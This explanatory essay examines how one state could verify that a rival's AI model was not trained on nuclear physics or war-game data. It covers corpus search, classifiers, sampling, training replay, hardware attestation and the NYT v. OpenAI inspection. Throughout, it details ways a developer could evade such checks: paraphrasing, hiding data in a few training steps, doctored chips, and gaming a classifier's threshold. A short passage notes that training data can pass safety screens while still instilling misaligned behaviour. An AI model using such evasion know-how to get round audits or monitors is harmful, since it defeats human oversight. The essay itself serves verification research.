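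A definition by subject would cover the thesis, but the parties would have to agree where physics ends. A first-year chemistry textbook explains electron orbitals, heat and the behaviour of gases. Counting it as physics would cost A much of chemistry as well, while not counting it would leave A with a decent introduction to quantum mechanics. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text, gives each document a primary subject label and allows a secondary one if the document fits two subjects. The labeller may also abstain. This works well for researchers choosing training data, but negotiators would still have to decide whether a document with "physics" as its secondary label is a breach.

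They would also have to decide how much text to judge at once. If the agreement applies to whole documents, A can keep a 900-page engineering manual that includes a 40-page chapter on shock waves. If it applies to individual passages, A has to cut the chapter, and the inspectors face many more borderline decisions.

The two governments could define physics in writing, with a few thousand example documents on which both have already ruled and a joint panel for new disputes. This seems more workable than writing a particular classifier into the agreement, so that a document is physics if the classifier scores it above 0.5, say. The classifier would avoid the argument, because its definition is exact and both sides can apply it, but A could also run it in private and reword its documents until they score 0.49. If B prevents this by keeping its classifier secret, A can't know whether it is complying.

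War games are no easier to define. Some commercial strategy games let players fight a modern war between real countries, with real ships and aircraft. An ordinary crawl of the web will collect their manuals, players' advice and records of matches. Most of it would teach a model little that B needs to fear, but there is no sharp line between a very detailed hobby game and a tool for training staff officers.

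Searching for B's name won't help much, because A could call the enemy Redland and keep B's coastline, ports and number of destroyers. The definition would have to depend on how closely the map and the forces resemble B's. B's inspectors might then confirm A's estimates of B's forces by objecting to a close match.

### Searching for known texts

With the right index, a program can find an exact phrase among trillions of words in less than a second. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Even a trillion positions need only about 40 halvings. *Infini-gram* indexed 5 trillion tokens in total, and on a corpus of 1.4 trillion it took less than 20 milliseconds on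 average to count a phrase. But the index needs 7 bytes per token, so a corpus of 20 trillion tokens would need a 140-terabyte index.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text. It stores the text in a compressed, rearranged form, keeps only one in every 32 positions, and computes the others during a search. This makes searches slower. Counting a very short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a 1,000-character query takes 25 seconds on the largest corpus. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one server, and calculate that 75 servers could have done it in 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that holds about a petabyte of text, would take 19 hours on 1,500 servers.

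They then used the index for something close to an audit. Developers try to keep test questions out of training data, since a model that has seen the questions will look cleverer than it is. For each question, Xu and colleagues took every string of 50 characters that began at a new word, and calculated

η = (strings that occur somewhere in the corpus) / (all strings from the question)

A question counted as clean if η was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. In one well-known reading test, up to 40% of the entries were contaminated. B's inspectors could do the same with a library of physics papers, and would recognise a paper even if A had removed its title or cut it into pieces.

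The method fails if A changes a few words in every line. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a program that also finds phrases with similar wording. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took 53.8 hours, and the index and text together filled 21.6 terabytes, about three times as much as the text alone. To find looser resemblances, a program can turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A search for neutron capture might then find a passage that describes the process without using the term.

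All these searches start from a query, so they find only what the inspectors think to look for. B's physicists can supply every paper they know, but not the unpublished reports of A's weapons laboratories, which B has more reason to worry about than anything in a journal.

### Classifying every document

A classifier doesn't need a query, so it could flag a report that nobody outside A has seen. *TaxCE* (2026) gives an idea of how much computing this would take. It describes a system that sorts documents by subject, using small language models for most of the reading. The system processed a million documents in under 10 hours on one mid-range graphics chip. At that rate, 20 billion documents would take at most 200,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 1,000 chips. A state that trains leading AI models could easily supply that much computing.

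Errors are a bigger obstacle. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents (its false-positive rate), a full scan of 20 billion documents yields 20 million false alarms. If the corpus contains 1,000 physics papers and the classifier finds 800 of them (a recall of 80%), only about one flagged document in 25,000 is a physics paper. Reviewing all the flagged documents at one minute each would take one person 333,000 hours, or about 167 working years.

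A stronger model could do most of this reviewing. *EpiLens* (2026) describes a system for classifying epidemiology papers that used about 3,500 input tokens and 1,400 output tokens to answer one question about one paper. At that rate, reviewing 20 million documents would take about 98 billion tokens, which a government could pay for. If the stronger model ruled out 99% of the false alarms, 200,000 would remain, and twenty people could read them in about a month. But if it also ruled out a tenth of the real physics papers it reviewed, overall recall would fall from 80% to 72%.

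A classifier with 80% recall could miss a whole set of physics papers, because it tends to fail on the same sorts of document every time. A government that meant to cheat would look for documents of those sorts. If the classifier instead missed each paper independently, with a probability of 20%, it would miss both of two papers only 4% of the time, and all of ten about once in ten million. Developers also usually measure recall on text that nobody has tried to disguise, so B can judge from the figure how well the classifier would catch A's mistakes, but can judge much less about whether it would catch A's deceptions.

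### What a random sample can show

To find out what the classifier has missed, the inspectors can draw documents at random and read them. If a fraction *f* of the corpus is excluded content, the chance that *n* random documents include none of it is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*fn*)

If a fraction *f* of the documents contain the content in question, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents misses all of them is about e^(−*fn*). This chance falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3, so the inspectors need a sample of about 3/*f* documents. A million physics papers among 20 billion documents are a fraction of 0.00005, so the inspectors need about 60,000 random documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. Reading them at a minute each takes 1,000 hours. If there are only 1,000 physics papers, the sample has to be about 60 million documents, and the reading takes a million hours.

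These figures hold only if the inspectors recognise every physics paper they draw. If they recognise only a fraction *r* of them, they need 3/(*rf*) documents, so at 80% each figure rises by a quarter.

| Physics papers among 20 billion documents | Sample needed if recall is perfect | Sample needed if recall is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 million | 7.5 million |
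| 1,000 | 60 million | 75 million |

If the inspectors read 60,000 documents without overlooking any physics and find none, they can be 95% confident that the corpus holds fewer than a million physics papers, but they can't conclude that it holds none. If it held only one, they would have to read 95% of the corpus, or 19 billion documents, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Whether a ceiling of a million papers is good enough depends on how many a model needs to learn the subject, and for a specialised field that may be few. The nuclear papers in the experiment by Roland and colleagues contained about 40 million tokens. If a typical paper has 10,000 tokens, that is only 4,000 papers, and the inspectors would have to sample 15 million documents to have a good chance of finding one. With a sample small enough for people to read, the inspectors would therefore catch A if it had not filtered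 its corpus at all, but would probably miss a specialist library that A had secretly added.

Inspectors can improve their odds by sampling more heavily from the parts of the corpus most likely to contain leftover physics. Developers tend to keep web pages, books, code and scientific papers in separate collections, and the scientific papers are the most likely place for it. This helps if A left the physics in through carelessness, but if A were cheating, it could hide the physics in an unrelated part of the corpus, such as among recipes.

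### War games that exist only as code

Because A could delete its war games after training on them, the inspectors also have to read the simulator, which is much shorter than the corpus. The main part of the code moves the forces and calculates what each radar detects and which missiles hit. It may be innocent, since the same code can simulate a war against B or against an invented country. The inspectors would learn more from the scoring rules and from the scenario files, which set out the map, the forces and their starting positions. The scoring rules may be only a few lines long, but an officer from B would understand their purpose.

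Reading the scenarios may not be enough, because a simulator can also generate them. Developers often vary the conditions at random so that a model learns general skills rather than memorising one map. A's generator might pick the length of the coast, the number of airfields and the range of the enemy's missiles from wide intervals centred on B's real figures. Most of the practice would then be against something very like B, even though no file described it. The inspectors would have to run the generator thousands of times and compare the results with B's geography and forces.

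With a language model, A might need almost no simulator. It could instruct two copies of the model to play opposing commanders and a third to judge who won. The scenario and the scoring rule would then each be a paragraph of English, so the inspectors would have to read the prompts that A used in training. If A instead did the scoring with a neural network trained on examples of good and bad plans, the rule wouldn't be written down anywhere, and the inspectors would have to examine those examples.

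A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a certain kind of output. In practice, though, the two states could agree to restrict the programs. A might promise that its simulators load scenarios only from one folder, and that it records the random numbers behind each game so that inspectors can replay any game they choose.

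Replaying randomly chosen games would work much better than sampling documents, because a model can pick up a fact from a few papers but needs a lot of practice to get good at a game. If 1% of A's training games were against B, the inspectors would need to replay only about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If A hid 1,000 such games among 10 million, the inspectors would need about 30,000 replays for the same chance, but so few games would probably teach the model very little by the standards of self-play.

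Courts have already let opponents read this sort of code. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) notes that the judge in the *New York Times* case let the newspapers examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection.

### Getting past the search

Translation defeats any search that compares characters. An English physics paper and its Korean translation share little except equations, numbers and perhaps the reference list. Inspectors could search for those, but A could remove the references and write the equations in words. A multilingual classifier or embedding would do better, though its recall is likely to be lower in languages with less training text.

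A language model can now paraphrase a million physics papers without a person reading any of them. A classifier should flag plain paraphrases, because they still read like physics. Physics rewritten in another genre is harder to catch. For example, a long series of puzzles about ripples in a tank could teach a model a good deal about waves, and a classifier might well label it as recreation.

Text searches can't find words or other content in images. Inspectors would first have to run text-recognition software on scanned pages, and that software will usually miss what is in a graph or a photograph of an apparatus, although a model that trains on images can learn from both. Recorded lectures raise a similar problem, because text searches can't find spoken words. To deal with text that A has compressed or encrypted, the two sides could agree to ban any file that inspectors can't read.

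Synthetic text, which AI models write for use in training, may be the hardest kind to screen. A textbook written by a language model has no published original that a search could find. Synthetic text can also affect a model in ways a reader wouldn't notice. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises 2025 research on "subliminal learning", in which one model's behavioural traits pass to another through hidden signals in the data the first model writes. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still change how a model behaves. Both results are about behaviour, and neither shows that anyone could secretly teach a model a whole body of physics this way. But they do mean that B can't rely on a clean screen to rule out everything the data might teach.

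### The search of OpenAI's training data

The closest real case began in December 2023, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models. Other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers needed to search OpenAI's training data to show what it had copied. OpenAI had agreed to a similar inspection in a suit by authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Futurism describes that inspection as the first time the company had let outsiders look at the data.

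The two sides agreed on the rules in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (October 2024). The inspectors worked in a secure room on a laptop that OpenAI provided, between 8:30 a.m. and 5:00 p.m. on business days. With notice, they could leave automated searches running around the clock. They could also ask OpenAI to install software, normally seven days ahead. They had to show photo identification and sign a log, and OpenAI could watch them from outside the room to make sure they copied nothing. They could write down the number of hits, file sizes and match scores, but no training data. They had to ask OpenAI for any extract they wanted for a court filing, and OpenAI had seven business days to hand it over or object.

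In another copyright case, Anthropic agreed to similar conditions, including a secure room and a file describing the layout of the data, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). The newspapers also needed a separate agreement with Microsoft covering the data Microsoft had used to post-train OpenAI's models (refine them after pretraining). In the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), Microsoft maintained that it had taken no part in other stages of training, and the newspapers reserved the right to dispute this. An auditing state could face the same difficulty if different companies had handled different stages.

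In a joint letter to the judge in November 2024, the News Plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They accused OpenAI of refusing to install some of their software, installing other programs incorrectly and shutting down searches that were still running. Lawyers and experts had by then spent 27 person-days in the room. OpenAI replied in the same letter that the newspapers' consultants had caused the trouble by overwhelming the system with malformed searches. It said it had organised hundreds of terabytes of data for them and installed hundreds of tools. It also said they had asked for programs to edit audio and maps, and for software that did not exist.

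The inspectors should have been able to handle the volume of data. At the speed that Xu and colleagues reported, 75 servers could index 300 terabytes of plain text in less than five days, though OpenAI's files were probably messier than plain text. But the inspectors also had to work on a machine that their opponent had built and controlled, and they needed the opponent's permission for every tool.

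On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' search results from one of their two virtual machines. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes a letter from the newspapers' lawyers saying that their programs were lost too. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not tell where their articles had been used. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)* reports that they had to redo a week's work, but that their lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* blames a settings change the *Times* had requested, on a drive meant only for temporary files, and says the newspapers only had to run their searches again. If such an accident happened while one nuclear power was auditing another, it could easily look like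 the destruction of evidence.

The worst dispute was over whether OpenAI could have searched the training data itself. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the judge that it had no tools for doing so efficiently. In a request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had already searched for their content several times. Some of their allegations concern an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They said they had established that the searches took place only when an OpenAI employee testified for a second time in April 2026. By their count, getting this far had taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings.

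OpenAI denies misleading anyone, and its spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August the company asked the judge to reject the sanctions request, Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. It had earlier told the newspapers that the Giraffe tool did not do what they were asking for. The company said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on requests for evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In early November 2026 the publishers, who by then claimed rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on the main issues, Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

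The newspapers had a much easier task than B's inspectors would. They owned the articles, so they could search for the exact text, and each article they found helped their case. They found millions within three weeks, but told the judge they did not know how many more there were. An audit for absence has to establish that number. The newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI identify the works itself. B could similarly ask A for its own filtering records and search results, and use the inspection to check them.

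If A withheld those records, B would have no judge to turn to. The newspapers could get a court order for an employee to testify again under oath, and even they took two years to get that far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible, even with deep access to a company's training processes, records and staff.

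## How could an auditor know that the data shown trained the model?

B learns nothing about A's model from even a perfect search of a corpus if A trained the model on something else. A could show the inspectors 20 billion clean documents, keep its physics papers on other disks, and train on both. The inspectors couldn't detect this from the finished model, because its weights are numbers and nobody can read a list of documents from them. B therefore needs evidence that links the corpus to the model.

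Most of the evidence has to come from the training run itself. A can commit to its data in advance so it can't swap the data later, B can repeat parts of the training, and the chips can sign records of what they processed. Without any of these measures, B can only test the finished model for traces of particular texts, which works much less well.

### Fixing the data in advance

A commitment relies on a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. If one letter of the file changes, the string is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A sends B the string and keeps the file. When A shows the file months later, B runs the same function on it and checks whether the result matches the string A sent.

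For a corpus, A would build a Merkle tree by hashing every document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. To prove that a document belongs to a corpus of 20 billion, A needs to hand over only the document and 35 strings, one for each level of the tree. The inspectors can therefore check random documents against the commitment without copying the whole corpus.

B would want fingerprints of more than the corpus. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme for further training of an existing model, in which the developer publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights, the run's manifest and the result. The scheme also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing else about the data. B would also want fingerprints of the training programs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during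 training.

A has to fingerprint its corpus before the first training step, and each checkpoint as soon as it exists. If it fingerprints the corpus only after training, it can substitute a clean corpus for the one it trained on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests further safeguards. If A's computation depends on a random number that B supplies, A can't have done it before B sent the number. If A also reports its intermediate results often, it has little time to invent them. But B must agree all this with A before training starts, so it can't be applied to a model that A has already trained.

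A commitment proves only that A hasn't since changed its claim about which data it used. A could still commit to a clean corpus and train on another. The tree is also little help in showing that a document is absent from the corpus. B could check that the hash of a particular physics paper isn't in the tree, but a copy with one extra space has a different hash.

### Repeating parts of the training

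In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined a proof of training data as a procedure that, with high probability, an honest developer passes and a developer who lies about its data fails. They offered tests that catch the known ways of cheating, but did not claim to have met this standard.

In the protocol proposed by Choi and colleagues, A gives B a transcript of the training run, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. B then looks for signs that the transcript is false. Choi and colleagues rejected the more obvious test, which is to train the whole model again and compare the two, because a government that checked every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

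A could fake a transcript by rigging the run. It could start the supposed training from weights that had already learned physics. Or it could arrange clean documents in an order that pushes the weights to wherever the secret documents had taken them. To prevent both, the protocol takes the starting weights and the order of the documents out of A's hands. They depend on a number called the seed:

*s* = H( H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r* )

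Here H is the hash function, the *d*'s are the documents, ∘ joins strings end to end, and *r* is a short random number that A picks so that it can run more than one experiment. A public random-number generator turns *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. B recomputes *s* from the data and checks that the first checkpoint matches. If A changes one character in any document, the starting weights and the order both change.

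A might still look for a clean corpus and a random seed that would produce the same final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network does, so a layer of *b* neurons has *b*! equivalent arrangements, and training from a random start could end near any of them. Ten neurons have 3.6 million arrangements, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

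B next checks that each checkpoint really came from the documents that A says preceded it. For this, Choi and colleagues used an effect that they believed nobody had documented before. They measured how well a model with weights *W* remembers a document *d* as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on texts held out of training − loss on *d*

where the loss is how badly the model predicts a text. Memory of a document peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it, then gradually faded. B can therefore take 1% of the documents from each segment (the stretch between two checkpoints) and see whether the next checkpoint remembers them unusually well. B also looks for sudden changes in the loss on held-out texts, and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.

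Finally, B retrains the suspicious segments and a few random ones. It starts from checkpoint *W*ᵢ₋₁, trains on the documents that A listed, and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, *Ŵ*ᵢ. The segment passes if

‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½( ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ ) < ε

The gap between the two versions must be small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment. The tolerance ε is needed because two honest runs never match exactly.

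B measures the loss on four samples, each 1% of the text. Measuring the loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the four measurements take 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%, of the compute used in the original run. Retraining takes additional compute, in proportion to the share of segments that B repeats.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments, and on another group's published checkpoints for models of up to a billion parameters. In one attack, they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, whose early data stayed secret. The weights changed abruptly at the join. When they hid this change by inserting checkpoints that averaged the two models, the inserted checkpoints failed the memory test because training had not produced them. The tests also detected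 segments in which training had left out as little as 5% of the listed documents.

Added documents were harder to catch, and for B they are the main worry. The memory test can't find them, because B can test only the documents it knows about. In the experiment, the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% more text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to one segment. The memory test didn't detect the addition, but the weights had moved unusually far, and retraining the segment exposed it. However, A could leave out as much declared text as it added, so that the weights moved a normal distance. B would then find the addition only if it happened to choose the right segment to retrain. Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

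### Why a small addition matters

This gap would be tolerable for many agreements, such as a limit on the total computing power of a training run, but not for a promise to leave out nuclear physics. Suppose A's run took 100 days and used 20 trillion tokens. At that speed, A could train on the 40 million tokens of nuclear papers from the experiment by Roland and colleagues in 17 seconds. That would be too little extra computing to matter under the limit, but it would completely break the promise about nuclear physics.

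It isn't clear how much a model would learn from 40 million tokens among 20 trillion, so A might need more. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens when they tried to reteach a model biology. Even that many would take only about two minutes of the 100-day run, and ten times as many would take 22 minutes.

Baker and colleagues make a similar point about methods that judge AI chips from outside, for example by their power use. They think these methods suit agreements under which a small fraction of undeclared computing does little harm. Under an agreement to exclude a specialised subject from training, that small fraction could do a lot of harm.

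### Exact replay

Since 2023, researchers have worked on the tolerance ε, which can let a small addition go undetected. The tolerance exists because computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digits. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the differences grow over many steps.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn eliminated the differences in results between machines. Gensyn released a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. Its software adds numbers in one fixed order on every kind of chip, feeds in the documents in an order that doesn't depend on the number of machines, and records a hash of the model's state at every step. An auditor can repeat any step on a single device, even an ordinary processor or an Apple chip, and get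 the same result to the last bit.

This method slows training considerably. The run took nearly 30 days on 48 chips, about five times as long as it would have taken with standard optimised software. The team could therefore use only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model had used, and their model does worse on standard tests. A state in a race would hesitate to accept these drawbacks. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes work on an alternative, which is to reproduce a graphics chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. This would put the burden on the auditor and, if it worked for a whole training run, might let A train at normal speed.

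Exact replay limits how A can hide extra training data. Suppose A wanted to add 40 million tokens of physics to a run like Gensyn's, which had about 85,000 steps of 4.7 million tokens each. If A spread the physics evenly, each step would contain about 470 tokens of it. An approximate comparison would presumably miss so small an amount, but an exact replay of any step would reveal it. A would therefore do better to put all the physics into nine steps and use the data it showed B in the rest. B would then have to replay about 28% of the steps, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those nine.

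A larger run is harder for B to check. If a run trains on 20 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps, each step holds 200 million tokens. The physics library then fits into one step, and B has to replay 95% of the run for a 95% chance of including that step. Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing such work among many volunteers, each of whom certifies a few steps. They can do this because they published all their data, which A would be very unlikely to do.

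Replay must also work for models trained on war games. The protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because A can't compute a seed from games that nobody has played yet. B could instead replay the games along with the training, but only if the model makes exactly the same moves the second time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab showed how to achieve this in September 2025. Language models can give different answers to the same question because the arithmetic changes with the number of requests a chip handles at once. The company rewrote the relevant programs and got identical answers 1,000 times in a row from a model with 8 billion parameters, though the first version reduced speed by about 61.5%. With another project, it then made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

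Even an exact replay is no better than the program that B replays. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the "training" code doesn't train at all. It overwrites the weights with values that A computed earlier and disguised as data. B could repeat every step and get a perfect match. B's programmers therefore have to read the code, and Baker and colleagues suggest making this easier by prescribing its form:

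*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Each *g* is a gradient, the direction to move the weights to better predict a batch of text, and *u* is the rule that turns gradients into a change in the weights. B can recompute the gradients with its own code and require *u* to be short, say under 10,000 characters, which leaves little room to hide a trick.

### Records signed by the hardware

Replay covers only the steps that B samples, while attestation could in principle cover all of them, because the chips keep the record. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how this could work with security features that some chips already have. Secret keys inside the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded first, together with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all data and code that arrive later. If A hands over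 its full logs, B can check them against the signatures.

A owns the building, so it has physical access to the chips. An attacker with that access can make a chip accept forged software by disturbing its voltage while it checks whether the software is genuine. In April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia offered an early version of the necessary features, but it worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it resisted sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne judged that signed records of this kind were probably not secure against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access.

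Baker and colleagues are no more encouraging, citing an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after making the chip, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the proposed devices mentioned earlier, are meant to be harder to cheat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small separate processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with both enclosed in a sealed case. If anyone tampers with the case, the device wipes its secret key and can no longer sign anything. The processor issues receipts that record the hashes of the data that went in and what the chip did with the data. It could also check the chip's work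 by redoing a random part of it. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor with 1/192 of the chip's power could keep up with one of them.

Petrie and colleagues briefly consider how such a device might show that A had *not* used a certain type of data. They suggest checking that everything A used came from known datasets that had already been audited, but call this solution naive. Its advantage is that B would check a positive claim, that every receipt matches an entry on an approved list, instead of having to prove that physics is absent from whatever A might have used. Someone would still have to search the listed datasets for physics. The method would suit books and web pages better than war games, because a simulator constantly produces new data and B would have to approve the simulator instead.

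None of this hardware was ready when its proposers wrote. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with the devices built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace ordinary chips at the leading edge of AI: one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become obsolete. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years.

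B also has to trust whoever made the device, which may well be a company in A's country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites the long-standing suspicion that America's National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. Publishing the design would help, and designing it jointly would help more, since each side could make the other justify every choice. If the two sides can't work together, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5% of the price of a chip to 10%.

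Inspectors would also watch the factories and take a random sample of finished devices apart. If they test one in 1,000 and A has doctored 1,000 devices, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 100 doctored devices it falls to about 10%. This would hardly matter for a limit on computing power, because 100 chips can't do much computing by the standards of a leading data centre, but it matters a lot for an exclusion. In large training runs each group of chips works through its own share of the text, so 100 chips in a data centre with 100,000 handle 0.1% of it, or 20 billion tokens in a run of 20 trillion. That is 500 times as much text as the nuclear papers in the experiment by Roland and colleagues.

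### Testing the finished model

If A kept no records, or B doesn't believe them, B can look for traces of excluded texts in the finished model, a method called membership inference. A model usually predicts a text better if the text was in its training data, so B feeds in a physics paper and measures the loss, or prediction error. A low loss isn't enough to show that the model trained on the paper, because some texts, such as papers that repeat standard definitions, are easy to predict anyway.

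The stronger methods correct for this by training other models for comparison. In the method known as LiRA, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text in their data and some without. It then asks which group the suspect model resembles:

Λ = *p*(loss | text in training data) / *p*(loss | text not in training data)

A likelihood ratio well above 1 suggests that the model trained on the text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. LiRA did better than chance, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random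 text from outside it.

With a test this weak, a negative result means very little. Suppose it flags 20% of the texts that a model trained on and 10% of those it didn't, which is about what a score slightly above 0.6 allows. B thinks there is an even chance that A used a certain paper, and the test doesn't flag it. The probability that A used it is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 47%

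B has learned almost nothing. It could learn more by testing a whole journal at once, because weak signals from hundreds of papers add up if their errors are independent. But it would need a comparison set of very similar papers that A certainly never had.

A could evade even a much better test in several ways. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memory of a text fades as training continues, and this test examines only the finished model. A could also paraphrase the papers before training, so that the model learned the physics but not the wording. B can't test for reports it has never seen. It would also have to train reference models, ideally as large as A's own, and the largest that Hayes and colleagues tested were tiny by 2026 standards.

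A positive result is more useful. If A's model completes page after page of a paper that A claims to have excluded, A needs to explain why. The explanation may be that a textbook on the approved list quoted the paper at length.

### What the methods prove together

Exact replay and signed records make up for each other's weaknesses. In the same run of 20 trillion tokens, 100,000 steps and 100,000 chips, A could hide 40 million tokens of warhead physics in a single step if B relied on replay alone, and B would have to replay 95,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. If B relied on signed records alone, A would need only a few doctored chips to hide the same data.

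Now suppose B has both, and A has doctored 100 chips. Those chips handle about 200,000 tokens per step, so A needs 200 steps to get all the physics through them. If B replays 1,500 steps, or 1.5% of the run, it has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 200. A might try to use fewer steps by having the doctored chips pass on results that it had computed elsewhere from the whole library, but one very large update would tend to produce the kind of jump in the weights that Choi and colleagues look for.

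The arithmetic is rough, and it doesn't hold if A has compromised every chip through a design flaw. B should therefore replay the steps on chips from suppliers it trusts. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could convert its code to run on B's hardware, and Gensyn's software already gives identical results on chips from different makers.

If all of this worked, B would know that a particular set of weights started as random numbers and was trained, using programs that B had read, on the corpus that A had fingerprinted and very little else. B's search of that corpus would then be evidence about that model, but not about any undeclared models A might have.

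No state could run the full combination soon. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research first. They described a data centre that both sides trust, where B could repeat A's work without stealing it, as "a tall order". B could fairly quickly have commitments, approximate replay of some segments, and signed records from chips that a determined government can probably defeat. These should catch A if it showed one corpus and trained on an entirely different one, but probably not if it trained on the corpus it showed plus one undisclosed specialist library.

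Replay is better suited to detecting war games, because secret practice against B would take many training steps to matter. It requires A's reinforcement learning to be exactly reproducible.

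## What about hidden models and training done after the audit?

Suppose the search and the replay both go well, and B is satisfied that one model was never trained on physics or on war games against B. A might still have another model that B has never heard of. A might also train the audited model on physics the following week, or use a model trained on physics to write training text for one that wasn't. B would need a different remedy for each of these.

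### Models that A has not declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues adapted these two checks to AI. To check that A's declaration is correct, B confirms that A trained its declared models as it described, on data that obey the rules. B can do this with replay, signed records and searches of the corpus. To check that the declaration is complete, B has to confirm that A's known data centres did no other large jobs, and that A has no data centres or scattered collections of chips that B doesn't know about.

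A government that means to cheat will choose the method its rival is least likely to detect. Suppose B would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a secret data centre only 30% of the time. A will then build the data centre, and B's chance of catching A will be 30%, however well B audits the declared corpus.

Baker and colleagues would track AI chips, because they are fairly specialised and a large training run needs thousands of them. Data and code take up little space, so A could hide them easily, and electricity has too many other uses to be worth tracking for this purpose.

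Accounting for a known data centre is like checking a taxi's mileage against its fares. B measures how long the chips were running, perhaps with an electricity meter on each server, and works out how long A's declared jobs should have taken:

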